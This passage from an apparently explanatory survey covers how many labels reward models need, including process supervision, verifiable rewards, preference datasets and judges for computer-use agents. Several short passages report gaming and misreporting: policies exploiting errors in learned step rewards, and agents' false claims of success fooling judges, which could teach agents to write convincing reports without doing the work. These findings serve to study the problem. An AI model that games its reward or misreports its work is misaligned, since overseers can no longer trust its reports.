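The logarithm comes from selecting the best answer in a sample. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels can at most identify the best relevant one among those. If quality follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in the number of random answers improves the best one by less than the previous increase did. The best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

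Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model that labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. The peak gain closely followed a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of labelled pairs and a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, going from 3,000 to 30,000 pairs adds 0.38b, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds 0.34b. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. The trend persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was looser.

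The bound also suggests that K, the KL divergence allowed to the policy, should grow with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units. The curve shows no obvious threshold at 2,000 comparisons, even though two or three of the ten reward models used in the main fit were trained on roughly that number or fewer.

This experiment used no human labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. The bell curve is a more serious limitation for a sparse task. If nearly all answers are equally wrong, most comparisons are ties, and the smooth curve would start only once successes were reasonably common.

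### Labelling steps instead of final answers

Most attempts at a hard mathematics problem are wrong, and labelling a whole attempt as wrong reveals little. *Let's Verify Step by Step* addresses this with PRM800K, a dataset in which people gave about 800,000 labels to the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or nearly 11 labels per solution. For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution.

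Suppose 1% of ten-step solutions are correct, and the first mistake in the others is equally likely at any step. A label saying whether a solution is correct then provides 0.08 bits of information on average, while a label that also locates the first mistake provides about 3.4 bits, roughly 40 times as much. Locating the mistake may not take the labeller much longer, because without an answer key they have to find a mistake anyway to show that a solution is wrong.

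The reward model trained on these labels chose among up to 1,860 attempts at each problem, and its choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The final-answer model was trained on over ten times as many solutions, but a program had graded them.

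The choice of solutions mattered too. The researchers mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. In a simulation where a large reward model gave the labels, each label on solutions chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Singh and colleagues similarly requested labels for the robot states that looked most like success.

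Step labels don't always reduce the total, however. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reaches a legal verdict in 12 steps. Each trajectory then needs 12 labels if every step is labelled, or one if only the verdict is. If every label takes the same effort, labelling steps saves work only if it cuts the number of trajectories needed more than twelvefold.

#### When are labels on outcomes enough?

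In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie give an exact form of the coverage condition under which labels on outcomes are enough. They fit step rewards so that their sum matches each trajectory's total. With N labelled trajectories of H steps, the error in predicting a policy's reward is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the data show it. For a given error, the number of labels grows in proportion to C.

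For random runs of the six-step chain, C is 4,096. In a maze with many routes to the same corridor, C can stay small even if no recorded run follows the whole best route. This is the theorem's main advance, because older bounds depended on how often the data contain the whole route, which can be exponentially rarer than its individual parts.

If a language model's state is everything it has written so far, two different openings never lead to the same state, and C becomes as large as the ratio for whole trajectories. The result is therefore more useful for robots than for language models that choose one token at a time. Using comparisons also multiplies the number of labels by e^(4V), where V is the largest total reward. This factor is about 55 if V is 1.

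The theorem also assumes that the data already exist. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when the agent has to collect its own data by exploring, some problems that are easy with a reward at each step are fundamentally harder with a reward only at the end.

#### Step labels without people

A program can estimate a step's value by letting the model finish the solution many times from that step and counting the correct answers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes this method and a related one based on tree search. Both replace human labels with computation, but they still need some of the continuations to succeed.

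How the estimates are converted into rewards also matters. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that rewarding the change (0.4) keeps the best policy optimal, whereas rewarding the new chance (0.6) can favour a worse policy. Rewarding the new chance can also create the same kind of "reward pits" as in Atari.

A model can sometimes learn to judge steps from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an information-theoretic argument for this. If a model accurately predicts whether solutions are correct, and correctness depends closely on the individual steps, its written reasoning must contain information about them. The argument fails if the model can guess the outcome from superficial clues, or if solutions with bad steps often succeed.

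*VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on learned step rewards can exploit the rewards' systematic errors without reasoning any better, which is a common problem with learned rewards.

### When a program can check the answer

For many mathematics problems, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, so no person needs to label the attempts and no learned reward model is necessary. People still have to supply problems with known answers, and the policy still has to get some of them right, because an automatic label on a failed attempt is no more informative than a human label.

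The check can also accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. This is probably why, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reward models trained on a large reward model's labels for whole solutions were better than those trained on automatic answer checks.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends automatic checking to individual steps. Each operation has declared input and output types, and a program checks that every step complies with them. This needs no step labels, but a step can pass the check and still be the wrong one to take.

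Open-ended proofs have no short answer to check against a reference. To build a test set for such problems, mathematical experts labelled solutions step by step, with three rounds of review (*Hard2Verify*, 2025). The work took more than 500 hours. Summaries and advice can't be checked simply either, because their quality depends on what readers want.

### Millions of preferences, then a few thousand

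Recent general-purpose reward models use far more comparisons than anyone could realistically commission for one robot task. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot deceptive answers, but only the larger models improved on questions with definite answers. Performance on subjective tastes showed no trend, which makes sense if millions of strangers' preferences are a poor guide to what one group wants.

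*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. People supervised the quality, but language-model judges guided by the human work did the labelling at scale, so 40 million is not the number of human judgements. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this mixture beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average, so careful data selection can matter more than model size.

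| Study | Labels | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | People |
| Gao and colleagues | 100,000 comparisons | A reward model |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step*, main dataset | About 800,000 step labels | People |
| Aouad and colleagues | Up to 300,000 comparisons | A reward model |
| *WorldPM* | About 15 million preferences | Forum users |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 40 million pairs, 26 million curated | People and language models |

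After such general training, a reward model can learn a new task from few labels. *GRAM* (2025) fine-tunes a pretrained reward model on 3,000 comparisons of summaries and gets about the same accuracy as with 92,000. Even 1,000 comparisons, half of Gao and colleagues' threshold, were enough for a good reward model. As with Hejna and Sadigh's robot tasks, these counts exclude the preferences used in the general training.

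Other methods need no new training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a transformer, the type of network behind language models, several pairs of answers along with one person's choices. The network uses the differences between the answers to infer what this person values and predict the next choice. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses a small set of labelled examples to steer the internal activity of a large model, which then evaluates answers. Both methods rely on the network already representing the quality that people care about, because a few examples can identify that quality but couldn't teach it from scratch.

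### Judging long tasks on a computer

An agent that books a flight or edits a spreadsheet looks at screenshots and responds by clicking and typing, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Of the tasks that language models do, this is the closest to sparse-reward control. *CUARewardBench* (2025) defines the two labels that a reward model for such agents should predict: whether the whole trajectory succeeded and whether each step was correct.

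Programs can check some outcomes, such as whether a file exists, but the rules they use are sometimes wrong. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports a blind human review of every trajectory in an existing benchmark on which the rules and a model-based judge gave opposite verdicts. The reviewers agreed with the judge more often than with the rules. An agent trained on SeekJudge's scores did at least as well in tests as one trained on the benchmark's rules. The human verdicts were used to test the judge, and the agent then trained without a person labelling each attempt.

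The judges also err in the more harmful direction, by accepting unfinished tasks as successes. *OSReward* (2026) compared many of them with human verdicts on four platforms and found that this was their dominant failure. They relied more on the agent's written account of its actions than on the screen, so a judge may accept an agent's false claim that it saved a file. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to write convincing reports instead of finishing tasks. The paper's own reward models, trained specifically to avoid this failure, matched commercial judges at much lower cost.

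Judges can transfer to new software. *SEAgent* (2025) trained a judge only on tasks in the Chrome browser, and it generalised well to other professional programs. The judge uses the whole trajectory, not just the last screenshot, which helps when the final screen doesn't show what happened earlier. However, menus and buttons look much alike across programs, and Chen found that robot detectors lost much more accuracy in unfamiliar laboratories.

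### Which findings apply to robots and games?

True reward should rise and then fall whenever a policy optimises an imperfect reward model, and a similar collapse occurred with the frozen Atari models. The coefficients don't carry over because they depend on the reward model and its data, and nobody has fitted them for a robot learning a sparse task. Asking people to label convincing failures and mark where an attempt first went wrong should also work for robots, provided people can see the mistake.

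The small label counts depend on pretraining. If a language model already solves 5% of a set of problems, about 285 of 3,000 comparisons of its answers will pair a success with a failure. For a robot arm that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about six of 3,000 will. A pretrained robot policy can make up much of this difference, but a reward model that can recognize an open door can't do so on its own.
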